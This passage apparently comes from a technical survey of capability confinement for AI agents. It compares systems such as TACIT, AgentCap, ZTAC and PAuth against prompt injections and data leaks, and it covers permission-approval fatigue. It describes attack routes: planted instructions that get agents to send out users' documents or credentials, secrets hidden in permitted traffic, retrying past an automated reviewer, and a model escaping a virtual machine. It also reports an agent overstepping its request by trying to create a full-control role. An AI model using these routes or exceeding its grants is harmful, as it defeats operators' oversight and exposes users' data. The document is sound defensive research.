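The invoice comparison covers what a hostile program could reach under each arrangement, but not whether a language model could still do its job. Four systems described in 2026 provide evidence on both. TACIT and LACUNA use a compiler to check the agent's code, AgentCap checks each tool call at a gateway, and a broker called ZTAC checks requests for files, programs and network connections.

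### How TACIT tracks capabilities

Odersky and colleagues built TACIT (Tracked Agent Capabilities In Types), a server that runs an agent's programs. The agent writes them in Scala, a general-purpose language, and the compiler checks each program before it runs. Programs can use files, the network and other processes only through a library of capabilities.

With capture checking, an experimental Scala feature, a function's type lists the capabilities the function may use. JavaScript functions don't declare this. A value of type T^{*a*, *b*} can use only the capabilities in its capture set, {*a*, *b*}, though it may not use all of them. For example, a function that writes text to a file called `report` has the type `String ->{report} Unit`. A function that only trims spaces from text has the type `String -> String` and is pure because its capture set is empty.

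TACIT uses pure functions to protect secrets. When a program reads a file that the host has marked as classified, it receives the text inside a wrapper called `Classified`:

```scala
val key: Classified[String] = readClassified("secrets/key.txt")

key.map(s => s.trim)                   // accepted
key.map { s => report.write(s); s }    // rejected
```

The `map` method applies a function to the hidden text and returns the result in a new wrapper, but it accepts only pure functions. The compiler rejects the last line because the function captures `report`. If the program prints a classified value, the agent sees only a row of asterisks, while the user sees the real text on a separate channel. The agent can also ask a trusted local model to summarise the text, and the summary stays wrapped.

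A sandbox can't prevent this kind of leak if the agent may both read private files and send data to a cloud-hosted model. In the invoice task, the total of wrapped invoices would also be wrapped, so `postTotal` could not accept it. The host would have to explicitly allow the accounting service to receive classified numbers.

Capture sets also limit how long a program can keep a capability. A program requests access to a directory and supplies a block of code that receives the capability. The block can't return anything whose type includes that capability, such as a function that would use it to open a file later. TACIT's compiler rejects a program that tries this before it runs, whereas a caretaker blocks the late call at run time.

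TACIT treats the model as a possible attacker and requires its code to pass the compiler. It doesn't try to stop planted text from influencing the model. The compiler's checks cover only actions that go through TACIT, so the project's README, lampepfl's *TACIT*, recommends disabling the agent's own file, shell and network tools.

### Safe mode as an allowlist

Ordinary Scala has features that could make a program's types hide the capabilities it uses. A type cast, for instance, tells the compiler to treat a value as having a different type. Safe mode therefore restricts programs in six ways:

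- They can't use unchecked type casts or pattern matches.
- They can't use the module of deliberately unsafe capability operations.
- They can't use the annotation that turns off certain compiler checks.
- They can't use reflection, which finds classes and methods by name at run time.
- They must compile with capture checking, tracking of changes to data, and checks for missing values.
- They can use global objects and functions only if their implementation is safe.

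Safe mode itself restricts the form of a program, so TACIT relies on an allowlisting filter. The compiler accepts only programs that it can type under safe mode's rules. The software company VirtusLab explains on its blog that programs can call a library only if somebody compiled it in safe mode or marked it as safe. An agent can't mark its own code as safe.

The bans on language features still have to be complete. If Scala had an unbanned feature that could drop a capability from a type, safe mode would accept programs that use it. Researchers have proved that the underlying type system is sound and checked the proofs by computer. Odersky and colleagues say a further argument would be needed to show that safe mode provides the protection it promises.

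Each library marked as safe also becomes part of the trusted base. Some of these libraries must perform their own checks at run time. For example, TACIT's file library rejects paths outside the directory that a program requested.

According to its README, TACIT enforced the subset with a weaker check than the compiler's own safe mode, which was still under development. TACIT used a validator that "checks for forbidden patterns", and its developers planned to switch to the official version later. The README's instructions for adding a database capability include listing the text patterns for Java's own database functions, because programs could otherwise bypass the capability. The validator is a denylist with the same weakness as the import search in SES.

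### TACIT's security and task scores

To test security, Odersky and colleagues gave agents a software project with a directory of API keys, a database and confidential documents. They paired each of 12 ordinary tasks with each of 10 prompt injections, making 120 trials. In another 11 trials, the user asked for secrets directly or impersonated someone with authority. They ran all 131 trials with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and with MiniMax M2.5, with and without the `Classified` wrapper. They counted a trial as a failure if any secret appeared in the agent's output.

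With the wrapper, neither model leaked anything. Without it, secrets leaked in 13 of 262 trials, 2 with Sonnet and 11 with MiniMax, so the comparison rests on few leaks. Sonnet resisted all 120 injections without the wrapper, so its injection trials provide little evidence about the compiler. The direct requests are more informative, because MiniMax revealed secrets in 8 of 11 without the wrapper.

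The wrapper did not reduce the share of ordinary tasks the agents completed. Sonnet completed 99.2% with the wrapper and 83.3% without it, while MiniMax completed 90.0% with it and 88.3% without it. Odersky and colleagues suspect that Sonnet's low score without the wrapper is partly an artefact, because Sonnet often exceeded its time budget or stopped to warn the user about an injection.

They also compared TACIT with ordinary tool calls on two benchmarks. On τ²-bench, which simulates customer service, they averaged ten runs of each task. SWE-bench Lite has 300 software issues from GitHub. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, with tool calls first and TACIT second.

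| Model | Airline service | Retail service | Software issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 43.8 / 45.2 | 53.3 / 57.0 | Not tested |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 58.4 / 61.0 | 75.1 / 77.5 | 43.3 / 41.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 57.8 / 58.6 | 74.6 / 75.5 | Not tested |

TACIT scored slightly higher on all the customer service tests, which Odersky and colleagues attribute to typed results and helpful compiler errors. At most 7.9% of programs in these tests needed another attempt after the compiler rejected them. TACIT did slightly worse on software issues. They suggest this is because such work relies more on shell commands, which are awkward to express through the capability library.

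Another test used AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants prompt injections in the emails, web pages and other material an agent reads. An attack succeeded in one of 1,926 trials. In that trial, the user had asked the agent to book a particular hotel, and an injection in the reviews recommended a different one. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews, which the benchmark counted as a success for the attacker.

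TACIT's task completion on AgentDojo is less impressive. With the model o4-mini-high, it scored lower in all four domains than CaMeL, an earlier defence that tracks untrusted data while a program runs. On office tasks, it scored 52.9% against CaMeL's 81.4%. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it scored higher than CaMeL in two domains and lower in two. Odersky and colleagues call the two systems' task completion comparable.

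Odersky and colleagues list three things that TACIT doesn't cover. An agent can produce a wrong answer using only permitted operations. It can leak classified data through timing. And if the host lets it start external programs, the compiler can't control what those programs do, so security depends on the list of permitted commands. They recommend adding a sandbox for that case.

### LACUNA and permissions set by scope

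*LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with TACIT, uses the same type system but lets the model write code inside a running program. A developer writes `agent[T](task)` where the program needs a value of type `T`. When the program reaches that point, the model writes code to produce the value, and the compiler checks the code as if the developer had typed it there.

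The model's code can use only the variables, functions and capabilities in scope at that point. If a developer brings a folder into scope for one call and the accounting service for another, the code written for the first call can read invoices but can't post anything. The type `T` also prevents the code from returning a function that keeps the folder for later. The developer therefore sets permissions by choosing where to place each call, without writing a separate policy.

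The compiler accepts or rejects each piece of code as a whole. In an example by Zhao and colleagues, the model's code subtracts 50 from a balance of 100 and then returns text where the program expects a number. The compiler rejects all of it, so the balance stays at 100. In a language that detects the error only at run time, the code would change the balance before the error was found.

Zhao and colleagues ran about 400 test cases that combine host code with generated code, and all passed. They then ran 392 customer service tasks from τ²-bench, once each. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, LACUNA solved 76.0%, while the benchmark's standard agent solved 90.0% with ordinary tool calls. That is about 55 fewer tasks, too many to attribute to chance, although Zhao and colleagues describe the result as "on par". With the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the scores were 29.1% and 33.2%, a difference that could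 be due to chance.

Writing correct Scala was part of the difficulty. In retail conversations, the compiler rejected 22.4% of the code from DeepSeek V4 Flash. For Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the rejection rate ranged from 3.2% in retail to 89% in telecommunications. Rejected code never runs, so these failures are safe, but the customer gets no help.

On AgentDojo, 8 of 1,898 attacks succeeded against LACUNA. Zhao and colleagues explain that the compiler doesn't stop an attacker from steering the model into misusing a capability that the task needs. The protection depends on how narrowly the developer sets the scope. Code can also bypass the scope by using Scala's reflection or starting other programs, so Zhao and colleagues recommend running LACUNA in safe mode.

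### AgentCap and capabilities checked at a gateway

*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) controls ordinary tool calls instead of programs, so the agent doesn't have to write in a special language. A wrapper intercepts every call and sends it to a policy engine. If the engine approves the call, it issues a signed token, and a gateway checks the token before passing the call to the tool.

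A token specifies one action and one resource, and it works only for a particular agent, session and stated purpose. It also has an expiry time and a call limit. In an example banking policy, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and permits one transfer, and the agent must already hold a token for reading the balance. Unlike a JavaScript reference, the token is data that an agent could copy. Tying it to one agent and session prevents another agent from using the copy.

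An agent can delegate part of its authority if the policy allows it. Let *b* be the number of calls a token permits, *e* its expiry time and *d* the number of further delegations allowed. The new token must have the same action and resource, and its values must satisfy

*b*′ ≤ *b*, *e*′ ≤ *e*, *d*′ < *d*.

Every chain of delegation therefore ends, and no agent in it can gain more authority than the one before it. Signatures and a gateway enforce this attenuation.

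The engine also checks where important arguments came from. A payment's recipient must appear in the user's request or another trusted source. If the recipient appears only in a document the agent read, the engine blocks the payment, even though the agent has permission to send money. A plain capability to call `send_money` would let the model choose the recipient.

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap against 949 attacks from AgentDojo and 1,054 from InjecAgent, another benchmark of prompt injections.

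| Benchmark and model | Attacks that succeeded without AgentCap | With AgentCap | Fall in ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% | 5.1% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% | 0% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% | 8.6% | 11.7 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% | 0% | 5.9 points |

The attacks that still worked fell into three groups. Some were meant only to make the agent write certain text, which a check on tool calls can't prevent. Others used an argument that the policy didn't protect, and the rest used a field that the policy's author hadn't labelled as untrusted. In the last two groups, the gateway enforced the policy, but the policy was incomplete.

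The researchers wrote each AgentDojo policy by hand from the tool descriptions and the user tasks, and froze it before the tests so they could not adjust the rules to fit the results. However, they already knew what users would ask for, which a company deploying an agent would know only in part. They also ran each test only once, so the table does not show how much the scores vary from run to run.

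AgentCap lowers an agent's trust score after each refused request, which may add a cost that these averages don't separate out. The default score starts at 0.8 and falls by 30% after a refusal, to 0.56. Each normal outcome then closes 1% of the gap to 1. The example banking policy requires a score of at least 0.8 for sending money. With those settings, an agent that made one mistake would need 79 normal outcomes before it could send money again, since 79 is the smallest *n* for which

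0.44 × 0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.2.

### The gap between names and objects

ZTAC (Zero-Trust Agent Cells) confines coding agents that work with files and command-line programs. Commey (2026), in *Names Are Not Objects*, argues that many attacks on such agents have the same cause. A check approves a name, and a later step connects that name to an object the check never examined. This can happen in five places:

- A file path may lead to a different file from the one it appears to name.
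- The arguments of a permitted command may change what the command does.
- Configuration files in a code repository may cause a permitted tool to run other code.
- A file that the agent writes may run later, when the developer opens the project in another tool.
- The target of a request may change after a person has approved it.

Hardy's compiler had the same weakness. A capability avoids it by referring to the object itself. ZTAC still accepts names from the agent, so it is a policy broker rather than a language-level capability system. It avoids the weakness by working out which object a name refers to, applying its rules to that object, and confirming the object's identity again before use.

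The agent runs in an operating-system sandbox, which Commey calls a cell. It can't open files in its workspace, start programs or use the network. It can only send signed requests to the broker, which may allow a request, refuse it or hold it for a person to review. Any program the broker starts runs in a second sandbox with rules derived from the same policy. An approval applies to one request on one object, works once and expires after ten minutes.

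The default policy for files in the workspace has 26 rules, and the broker allows any path that matches none of them, so ZTAC relies on a denylist to protect sensitive files there. Commey acknowledges that somebody has to maintain the rules for files that other tools may run, because a tool that the rules don't mention gets no protection.

Commey tested ZTAC against 74 scripted attacks and compared it with two simpler arrangements. The first was an allowlist of tools and commands, and the second added a command sandbox modelled on those in current products. The table shows how many attacks succeeded.

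| Category | Attacks | Allowlist | Allowlist and command sandbox | ZTAC | Held for review by ZTAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files | 15 | 11 | 7 | 0 | 5 |
| Running programs | 21 | 18 | 12 | 0 | 2 |
| Files that other tools run later | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 5 |
| Network | 9 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Forged or repeated requests | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Misused approvals | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Bypassing the broker | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
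| Total | 74 | 66 | 56 | 2 | 14 |

The two attacks that defeated ZTAC disguised a secret in traffic to a permitted address. The broker scans outgoing requests for recognisable keys, but it can't recognise every encoding. TACIT's wrapper instead prevents the program from sending classified data in any form.

The totals somewhat exaggerate ZTAC's advantage over the simpler arrangements because the last three categories contain 21 attacks on requests, approvals and the agent process itself, which the simpler arrangements don't defend. The difference is still large on the other 53 attacks. The allowlist failed to stop 45, the allowlist with a sandbox 35, and ZTAC 2. In replays of ten publicly disclosed incidents, the allowlist stopped none and the command sandbox failed to stop six, while ZTAC blocked seven and held three for review.

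Commey then removed parts of ZTAC to see what each contributed. Without the cell around the agent, all ten attempts to bypass the broker succeeded, which supports the case for removing ambient authority before adding narrower grants. Without the approval step, 18 more attacks succeeded. ZTAC shows reviewers the actual object, so they at least judge the right file, but these results depend on a reviewer who examines each request, and Commey did not study how reviewers behave.

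When Commey removed only the checks that confirm an object's identity, the difference was smaller. Applying the rules to the requested name instead of the actual file let five more attacks through. Removing the link between an approval and its object let two through, including one of those five. Other layers probably stopped some of the remaining attacks, so these figures may understate the value of the identity checks.

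ZTAC completed 43 of 46 ordinary operations, with eight requests for approval. It completed 4 of 7 longer workflows. The simpler arrangements completed all the operations and workflows. ZTAC failed workflows that needed a Python virtual environment, a program that started other programs, or a commit that automatically included every edited file. A request that did no work took about 4 milliseconds, which is negligible compared with the time a model takes to respond.

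These tests did not use a language model. Commey scripted both the attacks and the ordinary work, and ran them on one small Python project, only on macOS. Scripting separates failures of the broker from failures to mislead a model, but the tests don't show how well a real agent would handle ZTAC's refusals.

### Whether the attackers adapted

None of the four studies gave an attacker access to the finished defence and let them revise their attacks until one worked. AgentCap and LACUNA were tested on attacks from existing benchmarks, which were not designed for these systems. Odersky and colleagues wrote their ten injections for the project under test, and some contained Scala code for reading the secrets. But they used a fixed set of injections, designed to persuade the model rather than to find a flaw in the compiler or the library.

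When TACIT was tested with direct requests for secrets, the agent could adapt a little by reading a compiler error and trying again within the same trial, so a model willing to comply had several chances. But neither model was told to study TACIT for weaknesses, and both are weaker than the best models available by the end of 2026.

Commey's attacks suited the defence better because Commey designed both. Writing the attacks and reviewing the code exposed eight flaws in ZTAC, seven of them gaps between a name and an object. Commey fixed all eight before the final tests and added a check for each. The final score therefore measures ZTAC against attacks that had already helped to improve it, and an outsider might find others. Commey reports that extending the suite "kept finding new aliases".

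When a defence relies on prompting or training a model, resisting a fixed set of attacks is weak evidence that it works, because a new wording may succeed where the old one failed. It is somewhat better evidence for these systems. If TACIT's compiler is correct, for example, no wording can make it accept an impure function where it requires a pure one. An adaptive attacker would look for an error in the compiler, a wrapper that grants too much access, or an argument that the policy leaves unprotected. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao found the last kind of gap without using an adaptive attacker.

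### How much useful work was lost

The studies used different tasks and models, so their scores can't be used to rank the designs. Each design is compared below with the ordinary agent or simpler arrangement tested in the same study.

| System | Attacks that succeeded | Change in useful work |
|---|---|---|
| TACIT | 0 of 262 in its own tests, 1 of 1,926 on AgentDojo | From 1.7 points lower to 3.7 points higher |
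| LACUNA | 8 of 1,898 on AgentDojo | 4 to 14 points lower |
| AgentCap | None with GPT-5.4, 5 to 9% with GPT-4o | 3 to 12 points lower |
| ZTAC | 2 of 74, with 14 held for review | 3 of 46 operations and 3 of 7 workflows failed |

TACIT's small losses were measured in tests where the host provided a suitable function for almost everything the agent had to do. On τ²-bench, each tool became a Scala function, and the agent needed no other powers. Writing such functions takes some work, and Odersky and colleagues report about 1,000 lines of reusable Scala for the library and a few hundred more for each customer service domain.

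LACUNA had similar functions on the same benchmark but still lost 14 points with its better model. The model's code also had to manage the conversation from one turn to the next, and Zhao and colleagues had turned off the models' reasoning. Some of the loss may therefore come from this way of programming rather than from confinement. The researchers did not test LACUNA without its checks, which would have separated the two effects.

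ZTAC's losses have a clearer cause, because each failed operation needed something the policy forbids. Build tools routinely start other programs, and Commey blocks this because a program left running could change a file after it is checked but before it is used. In Santos-Grueiro's tests of temporary grants, agents also lost work when the contract ended access too early. A more permissive rule would have let the agent finish in both cases, but the host would then have needed another way to control what the extra access allowed. Commey suggests one for Linux, where the operating system can guarantee that any program a request starts will end when the request does.

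## What capability confinement leaves open against a strong model

Capability confinement limits what an agent's program can reach, but the program can still misuse anything within those limits. Confinement also depends on people granting the right capabilities and on software enforcing the limits correctly. A more capable model increases these risks because it may find a harmful use of a granted capability, or a flaw in the enforcement software, that a weaker model would miss.

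### Misusing a power the task needs

An agent that is allowed to send email can send the wrong email. The host can restrict the agent to one recipient, but if the agent has to write the text, the host can't guarantee that the text is right.

Many agent systems don't even restrict the recipient. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examines the public source code of two frameworks for building agents, LangChain/LangGraph and LlamaIndex, and of a toolkit that connects agents to the payment company Stripe. All three limit which tools a model can call, but by default none checks whether the arguments the model supplies are authorized. LangChain, for instance, finds the tool by name, usually checks that the arguments have the right form, and runs the tool, so a well-formed account number passes even if it belongs to an attacker.

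An application built this way is a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler. The model names the account, and the application supplies the authority to pay it. (The "capability gates" in the title are lists of available tools, not object capabilities.) In a test with a simulated payment system, LangChain's default code redirected a merchant's payouts to an unauthorized account. Mellafe Zuvic's own checker, ScopeGate, refused the identical request. ScopeGate applies these rules to every call:

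1. The operator's policy must list the tool.
2. Restricted arguments, such as an account, must have a value on the policy's list.
3. An amount of money must be an ordinary number between zero and a ceiling.
4. Where the policy requires it, the call must come with a key that guards against repeats.
5. ScopeGate refuses everything else, including any call that causes an error in the checker.

No part of the policy may come from a model, because planted text that changes the call could then change the policy too. ScopeGate refused all 48 prepared attacks. In another test, an attacking model read the reason for each refusal and tried again, and ScopeGate refused all 29 of its unauthorized requests. It allowed all ten legitimate ones. The tests were small and were run by the system's own developer. They exposed a flaw in an early version, which accepted an amount that was not a number.

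Object capabilities can remove the agent's choice of account. If a merchant has only one account, the host can give the agent a payout object that takes no account argument. This doesn't work for an agent that refunds many customers, so the host still has to check which customer the agent chose.

Hagverdiyev (2026), in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, measured the effect of fixed limits on actions and resources. Five small models worked through 128 scenarios involving files, calendars, email and payments. After a model had read planted text, Hagverdiyev recorded its next request and submitted it with broad credentials and with three kinds of narrow ones. Of the 2,054 requests that fell outside the models' tasks, 1,649 succeeded with the broad credentials and none with the narrow ones, as should happen when limits are enforced correctly.

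In an earlier pilot, a model paid a legitimate bill twice. Both payments were within the limits, because a fixed list of actions and resources does not depend on what the agent has already done. The wrapper in the invoice example solves this for one case by recording that it has posted a total.

Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond OAuth*, describe PAuth, which authorizes only the exact operation that a task implies. Each server receives the user's request and works out which call to expect. Suppose the user asks to pay a quarter of their Citi balance from their Chase account. Chase then expects

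transfer(user, Citi, balance / 4).

Citi signs the balance it reports, so the agent can't alter the figure. If the balance is $400, Chase accepts a payment of $100 but asks the user about one of $101.

PAuth accepted all 100 legitimate tasks in a benchmark and stopped all 634 adversarial calls. Hagverdiyev points out that a stopped call was one that sent the user a permission request, and that only 71 of the 100 tasks passed without such a request when they kept their original, less specific wording. PAuth also depends on each server's language model to translate the task correctly, and on the user to review every task before submitting it.

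### Who may widen a grant

An agent reads the user's request, its instructions, the descriptions of its tools and the results of earlier steps as one body of text. Zheng, Zhang and Mao (2026) argue in *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* that each of these sources should be able to fill only certain parts of a grant.

| Source | What it may supply |
|---|---|
| User's request | The goal, the selected files, the destinations and any approvals |
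| Workflow instructions | The procedure |
| Tool descriptions | The available calls and the scope of their credentials |
| Results of earlier steps | Observed values |

In one example, a user asks an agent to extract tables from two PDFs and report the results in a named code repository. The PDFs may supply the numbers in the tables and some of the report's text, but only the user may choose the repository. If hidden text in a PDF names a different repository, the system rejects the grant. A list of permitted tools can't express this rule, because the agent would use the same tool for either repository.

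IntentCap lets a language model propose a lease, which is a short-lived grant for one operation with its arguments, budget and expiry time. A conventional program then checks that each value came from a permitted source and that the lease doesn't exceed what the user authorized. The language model can't widen a grant even if an attacker controls it completely, because it only makes proposals.

Zheng and colleagues replayed events from four benchmarks. IntentCap wrongly accepted none of 3,746 security-sensitive events and, in a separate test, covered all 3,813 legitimate actions. But when they merged the four sources into one trusted source, it wrongly accepted 94% of the events it should have rejected (3,593 of 3,823). The protection therefore depends heavily on keeping the sources separate.

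The IntentCap evaluation does not yet cover attacks on a running agent or attackers who adapt to how IntentCap labels its sources. A PDF can still put false figures in the tables because it is allowed to supply those values.

A host can also derive grants from the task description alone. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, trained a small classifier to predict which of 15 permissions an office task needs. Limits based on an employee's role removed 27.9% of unnecessary exposure, and adding the classifier raised this to 84.4%. Both figures give riskier permissions more weight.

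But 21% of the test tasks lost at least one permission they needed, and the 84.4% figure includes those mistakes as exposure removed. The classifier was about as accurate as a much larger general-purpose model, so the component that decides on grants doesn't have to be as capable as the agent. It does need a trustworthy task description, because an attacker who can change the description can obtain a wider grant.

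### People who approve almost everything

When the host can't determine the right grant automatically, it usually asks a person. Anthropic first reported that people approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the rate had risen to 97% by August 2026 and describes an experiment that tests how carefully people read the prompts.

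Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, since it was promoting an automatic reviewer that blocked 89% of the same commands.

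People may hand out capabilities carelessly, just as some already give agents far more permission than a task needs. In June 2026, almost half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that lets the agent run some shell commands without asking. Many of these rules allow any Python or Node.js program, which is almost the same as allowing everything.

Asking people to set rules in advance may not help. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. Participants either approved each action themselves, supervised with the help of an automatic reviewer, or first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action.

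| Arrangement | Unrequested actions blocked | Prompts per person |
|---|---|---|
| Approving every action | 59.6% | 18.0 |
| Automatic reviewer | 53.9% | 10.0 |
| Rules set in advance | 39.6% | 10.9 |

Participants who set rules chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off most decisions. They later approved 67% of the prompts for unrequested actions, compared with 40% among people who were asked to approve every action. The difference in blocking between the rules and the automatic reviewer could be due to chance. Yan also recruited some of the participants who set rules later than the rest, so the groups were not fully randomized.

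Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue, not a lasting preference. A host that turns them into a permanent grant could therefore make a tired person's mistake permanent. They also recommend letting users choose between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach, because an agent that is refused only one action may try the same thing another way.

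Confinement can reduce how often users are asked for permission. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that an operating-system sandbox cut Claude Code's permission prompts by 84%, because the agent could act freely inside it. Users may also judge a set of capabilities more carefully if the host asks for approval when the agent presents its plan, since Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests.

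### Leaks through permitted channels

Anthropic describes a leak through a permitted destination. Its product Claude Cowork was allowed to contact Anthropic's own servers, and instructions planted in a file led the agent to send the user's documents to an attacker's account there. The sandbox allowed the transfer because it checked only the destination.

Anthropic concluded that allowing a domain is better understood as "a capability grant" covering every function available there. It now allows only requests that carry the session's own token. This narrower grant works however capable the model is, as long as the token checker works correctly.

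The same approach helps when the user has been deceived. In an internal exercise, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude harmful instructions that looked like an ordinary task. Claude sent the employee's credentials to an outside address in 24 of 25 runs. A reviewer that compares the agent's actions with the user's request would have found nothing wrong, but a sandbox without access to the credentials or the outside address would have prevented the leak.

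It is harder to stop a program from hiding data in output that the task requires, which is how two attacks defeated ZTAC. The host can at least calculate how much data could escape. If a program may send *n* messages, each chosen from *M* possibilities, the messages can carry at most

*n* log₂ *M* bits.

Limiting a program's output protects a key well if the program sends one number a month, but poorly if it writes emails. An invoice total carries about 22 bits, so a program that could store a 128-bit key between runs would need six monthly totals to leak it. An email of 1,000 characters, each chosen from 64 symbols, carries up to 6,000 bits, enough for 46 such keys.

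The formula covers only the content of messages, not Lampson's covert channels. A stronger model might find a better encoding or a channel that the host's developers overlooked, but it can't exceed the limit of a correctly measured channel. The host can avoid the problem by keeping the secret from any program that writes to outsiders.

### Harm done later by other software

The calculation of what a program can reach follows the program's references to other objects. It does not include software that later reads what the program wrote, since the program may hold no reference to that software. For example, an agent that can write to only one folder could still cause harm if a tool with more authority executes the files there.

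Trusted records carry the same risk. *AGATE* (2026) describes a scenario in which an agent is allowed to add records to a history, and a later step could approve a payment based on such a record. Permission to add records doesn't make them true. The test measured only the request to write the record, and the later payment was hypothetical.

Agents can also mislead themselves or each other. Anthropic warns that an agent reloads any instructions planted in its saved memory each time it starts. An agent that delegates work to another may trust the second agent's report more than the web page it is based on, even though the report may repeat instructions planted in the page.

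Hosts can limit this harm by treating everything an agent writes as untrusted input, even if the agent had permission to write it. Claude Code once processed a project's settings before asking the user whether to trust the project, so anyone who controlled those settings could run code without the user's consent. Anthropic fixed this by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer first. Starting each task in a fresh environment also removes anything planted during earlier tasks, but the host still has to check whatever it carries over.

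### Flaws in the trusted base

Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) reports that a frontier model found previously unknown flaws in a standard virtual machine and used them to escape.

A model that finds a serious flaw in the engine, the compiler or the kernel may be able to bypass a programming language's guarantees, even with every compartment, frozen object and wrapper still in place. Anthropic earlier wrote that standard isolation tools held up in its products, while components it built itself failed. Operators who run models skilled at finding flaws can no longer rely on standard tools holding up.

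A smaller trusted base gives an attacker fewer flaws to find. The model that escaped the standard virtual machine did not escape Firecracker, a simpler one built for security, in the time it had. Trail of Bits thinks it might have succeeded with more time. Shrinking the trusted base therefore makes an attack harder, but doesn't stop an attacker who can find the remaining flaws.

Independent layers also make confinement harder to break. If an attacker has a 0.1 chance of breaking each of two layers, and the layers fail independently, the chance of breaking both is 0.01. But if both layers depend on the same kernel, and the attacker has a 0.05 chance of finding a kernel flaw that defeats them together, the chance of breaking both is at least 0.05. Layers that share no components are therefore much more useful. A stronger model is more likely to break each layer. If its chance is 0.5 per layer,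 it will break two independent layers a quarter of the time.

A machine-checked proof can cover every program an attacker might write, so the attacker's skill makes no difference as long as the proof's assumptions hold. *Formalizing, Verifying and Applying ISA Security Guarantees as Universal Contracts* (2023) defines capability safety as a limit on the authority of arbitrary untrusted code, and states it as a contract for each step of a simple processor that enforces capabilities. As with caretakers and membranes, tracing references isn't enough, so the proof must also show that calls to trusted objects don't break the system's rules.

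Researchers have also proved that seL4, a small, practical capability-based kernel, limits what each program can change and how its authority can grow. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* explains that on some processors an automatic tool also verifies the compiled kernel, so users don't have to trust the compiler. The proof that secrets don't leak covers leaks through storage inside the kernel but not through timing.

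Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has applied similar methods to ordinary servers. Its Nitro Isolation Engine, which keeps customers' virtual machines apart, runs on all AWS servers with Graviton5 processors. According to PLDI's *Deep dive into the AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, engineers used a proof assistant to verify that the engine behaves as specified and isolates the virtual machines.

These proofs don't cover everything an agent's host relies on. If the host runs programs in V8 on one of Amazon's verified servers, the proof covers the boundary between virtual machines but not the JavaScript engine inside. The proof also doesn't help if the operator has given the virtual machine an access token that grants too much access. The proofs of TACIT's type system likewise don't cover the whole compiler or its file library. A strong model would look for flaws in these unproved parts and in the proofs'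 assumptions about the hardware.

Short-lived grants, like other forms of revocation, limit how long an attacker can use a stolen power. No model can use an expired token if a server outside the sandbox checks it correctly. But a faster model can do more with the token before it expires. A faster model can also do more within a limit on an agent's running time, which Trail of Bits recommends together with minimal privileges, monitoring and a fresh environment for each use.

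### Whether the limits favour filters

A pattern filter on the program's text has most of the same limits, and in several cases it copes with them less well.

| Limit | Does a pattern filter share it? |
|---|---|
| Misuse of a needed power | Yes, and it often can't see the values a program computes |
| Grants that are too wide | Yes, when people write broad allow rules or approve by habit |
| Leaks through permitted output | Yes, because it can't recognise every encoding |
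| Harm done later | Yes, although it may recognise some dangerous files |
| Flaws in the trusted base | Yes, and its own parser adds more code that has to be correct |

ScopeGate checks the actual arguments of a call, as the wrappers in the invoice example do. Although it compares those values with a list, it is weak evidence for filters, which check the program's text.

A reviewer that compares an agent's actions with the user's request can also catch misuse that neither a pattern filter nor a capability would prevent. In one case at Anthropic, a user asked for read-only access to billing data, and the agent tried to create a role with full control of the account. Claude Code's automatic reviewer detected the mismatch. The agent had enough authority to create the role, so the error could be found only by comparing the action with the request.

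Such a reviewer sometimes fails, and an attacker can try again. After Anthropic improved its reviewer, it missed 7% of a set of artificial attacks. If each attempt had an independent 7% chance of success, at least one of *n* attempts would succeed with probability

1 − 0.93ⁿ.

The chance that at least one attempt gets past the reviewer is about 20% for three attempts and 77% for 20. Claude Code's limits on repeated blocks therefore matter as much as the reviewer's accuracy. Real attempts are not independent, and a model that learns from each refusal could do better than these figures suggest.

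An allowlist filter that accepts only arithmetic, simple loops and a few approved functions exposes far less of the engine to attack than a compartment does. Code in a compartment can use almost all of JavaScript, so it can search much of the engine for flaws. A host that needs only short programs, such as the invoice total, can combine such a filter with narrow capabilities.
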